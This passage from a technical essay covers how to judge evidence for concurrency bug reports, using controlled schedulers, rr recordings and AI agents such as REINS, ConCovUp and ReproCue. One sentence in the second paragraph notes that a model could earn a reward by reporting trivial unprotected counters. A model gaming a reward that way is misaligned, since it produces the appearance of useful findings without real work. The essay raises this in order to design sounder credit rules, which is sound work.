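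Some dangerous races are not data races. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) gives an example from SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly. SpiderMonkey keeps a list of compiled code, protected by a lock, and a separate flag that records whether the list has anything in it. One thread removes the last entry and is about to set the flag to false when another thread adds a new entry and sets the flag to true. The first thread then sets the flag to false, even though the list is no longer empty. As a result, SpiderMonkey skips a safety check it should make, and the next invalid memory access crashes the browser. A data race detector should find nothing wrong, because the lock protects every use of the list and the flag's type is safe to share between threads.

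A race report is better evidence than a written description because it comes from code that ran, but it should earn less credit than a demonstration of harm. A judge could give the report a small credit, or just pass it to a maintainer, and give the rest when the finder shows what damage the race can do. A control run can't show whether the race is harmful, because adding a lock removes the report either way. Full credit for every report would be a particularly bad training reward, since a model could earn it by reporting unprotected counters.

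### Whether the forced order can happen

The scheduler that Burckhardt and colleagues built cannot force an order that is impossible in the unmodified program, because it chooses only among threads that are able to run. In the session race, it only holds A back between its lookup and its write, as an ordinary kernel sometimes does. This answers the main objection to controlled schedulers, which is that they may force an impossible order. That is a serious concern with a debugger, which can move a thread past a lock.

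The harness can cause more trouble than the scheduler. Suppose the real server handles each user's messages one at a time, but the harness calls the request and logout functions from two threads at once. The scheduler will find the harmful order, and AddressSanitizer will correctly report a use-after-free. But no user of the real server could trigger this bug, because the logout always waits for the request to finish.

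Some orders are possible but extremely unlikely. If the logout can't come until ten seconds after the lookup, the scheduler has to pause A for those ten seconds. But real pauses can be long. O'Callahan believes the Android failure happened because the phone ran none of the browser's threads for more than half a second.

The best reply to the objection is a recording of the original program. Since rr runs unmodified programs with their real locks, a recorded failure shows that the order can happen. Chaos mode does not weaken this evidence much, because it delays threads but does not let them bypass locks. The judge must record the real server, because a recording of the harness would be open to the same objection. STAR Labs did not need such a recording for the packet scheduler race, because its intern made the race happen faster on an unmodified kernel.

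If a recording is impossible, the finder can argue separately that the order can occur. For the session race, this means listing the locks each thread holds at each step, showing that none makes B wait for A, and explaining how a user could send a request and a logout at the same time. A maintainer can check each claim against the code. If the argument holds up, anyone who still objects should have to name the lock or rule that prevents the order.

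A judge should give some credit for a forced failure even without either reply, because the failure shows that the order is harmful if it occurs. The finder should get full credit only after showing that the order can occur.

### Agents that control the schedule

REINS, a system by Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, lets an AI agent plan the order in which threads run. The agent studies which threads shared which variables during ordinary runs, reads the surrounding code and suggests a possible bug. It then writes a plan with a few ordering rules and, where necessary, the value a variable must have at a certain moment. For SpiderMonkey, the successful plan put four events in order and required the flag to be true just before the first thread set it to false.

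Before running a plan, REINS checks that the variables and lines of code in the plan exist, which catches some of the details the model made up. The scheduler then follows the plan and makes all other choices at random. If the program fails as predicted, REINS saves all of the scheduler's decisions so that anyone can replay the failure.

The plan also makes a run without a failure more informative. Normally, the judge cannot tell whether such a run missed the race window or is evidence against the claim. REINS records how much of the plan took place. If every event happened in the planned order and the program still worked correctly, the agent has a good reason to revise its theory. If the run departed from the plan after the second event, it provides little evidence about the bug.

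Zhang and colleagues compared REINS with schedulers that had no agent, giving each the same amount of time. On RaceBench, the largest of three benchmarks, REINS found 38 more bugs than the best of these schedulers. It also found six previously unknown bugs in two real projects, and developers have confirmed three. REINS looks for crashes, failed internal checks and programs that stop responding, so it would miss a race that produces a wrong answer without causing any of these.

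Both schedulers and detectors need a test that uses several threads, but most fuzzing harnesses use only one. *ConCovUp* (2026) describes agents that write multithreaded tests with help from program analysis. Across nine libraries, their tests covered an average of 68.1% of shared-memory accesses, compared with 36.6% for an ordinary Claude Code agent. Coverage measures how much of the relevant code the tests reached, so nearly doubling it may not nearly double the number of bugs found.

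Fuzzers have looked for races in the Linux kernel for several years. *Breaking the Coupling* (2026) presents a newer fuzzer and cites KRACE (2020), which is for filesystems, and SegFuzz (2023), which explores thread orders one segment at a time. An agent can help after a fuzzer finds a crash. In the case for which Google paid $10,000, Bajaj and colleagues used an agent that worked out from the crash report that a race was the likely cause, then wrote a proof to test the idea. One thread was sending a packet through a list of network devices while another added a device to the list.

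K-REPRO's agents had a debugger but no controlled scheduler. They rarely had trouble reaching the right code. In all 29 failed attempts where the stronger model had set a breakpoint, the kernel reached it. Pu and colleagues say that success with races depended mainly on understanding the necessary concurrency and triggering it. A controlled scheduler could help only with triggering it.

*Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes ReproCue, a system for producing proofs of bugs that an AI reviewer has described only in words. ReproCue learns the usual steps for each part of the kernel from old bugs it has reproduced. One agent then writes the proof while another adjusts the kernel's settings and virtual machine. ReproCue produced working proofs for 49 of 100 recent reviews, compared with ten for an earlier AI system and nine for a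 fuzzer aimed at the suspect code.

Maintainers confirmed 69.4% of the reports that came with one of these proofs, compared with 9.3% of reports that had only text. Some of that difference is probably selection, since a false report is unlikely to yield a working proof and would stay in the text-only group. The figures also cover all kinds of bugs, not just intermittent ones. Wu and colleagues note that reproducing a race may require controlling the order in which threads run, and a system that learns only from successful reproductions will have fewer races to learn from.

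### Bugs still out of reach

Bugs that depend on memory ordering in real hardware are the clearest gap. Both rr and the scheduler that Burckhardt and colleagues built run only one thread at a time, so each thread sees the others' writes in the order they were made, and the stale read on an Arm processor can never appear. *OmniLink* (2026), which describes a tool for checking concurrent systems, reports that rr could replay the behavior of every system in its tests except for these effects.

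A race detector can sometimes help, even on an x86 machine. If a program uses a plain flag to announce that data is ready, nothing orders the write and the read, and ThreadSanitizer can report the conflict even if no stale read occurs. Another approach is to reorder memory accesses in software, as the hardware might. *Breaking the Coupling* cites OZZ, a 2024 tool that does this inside a running kernel to find such bugs. This raises another form of the feasibility objection, because the judge has to check that a real processor could reorder those accesses in the same way.

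Hardware also limited where people could use rr in 2017. An attempt to port it to Arm had failed because interrupts can make Arm's atomic memory operations fail and retry, which changes the branch count. Most cloud providers did not let customers use the counter that rr needs. rr also blocked direct access to the graphics processor, so it could not capture a race between a program and its graphics hardware.

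For some failures, nobody finds the right order, as happened with five of MongoDB's. If a finder reports such a bug, the judge can only count how often it causes a failure.
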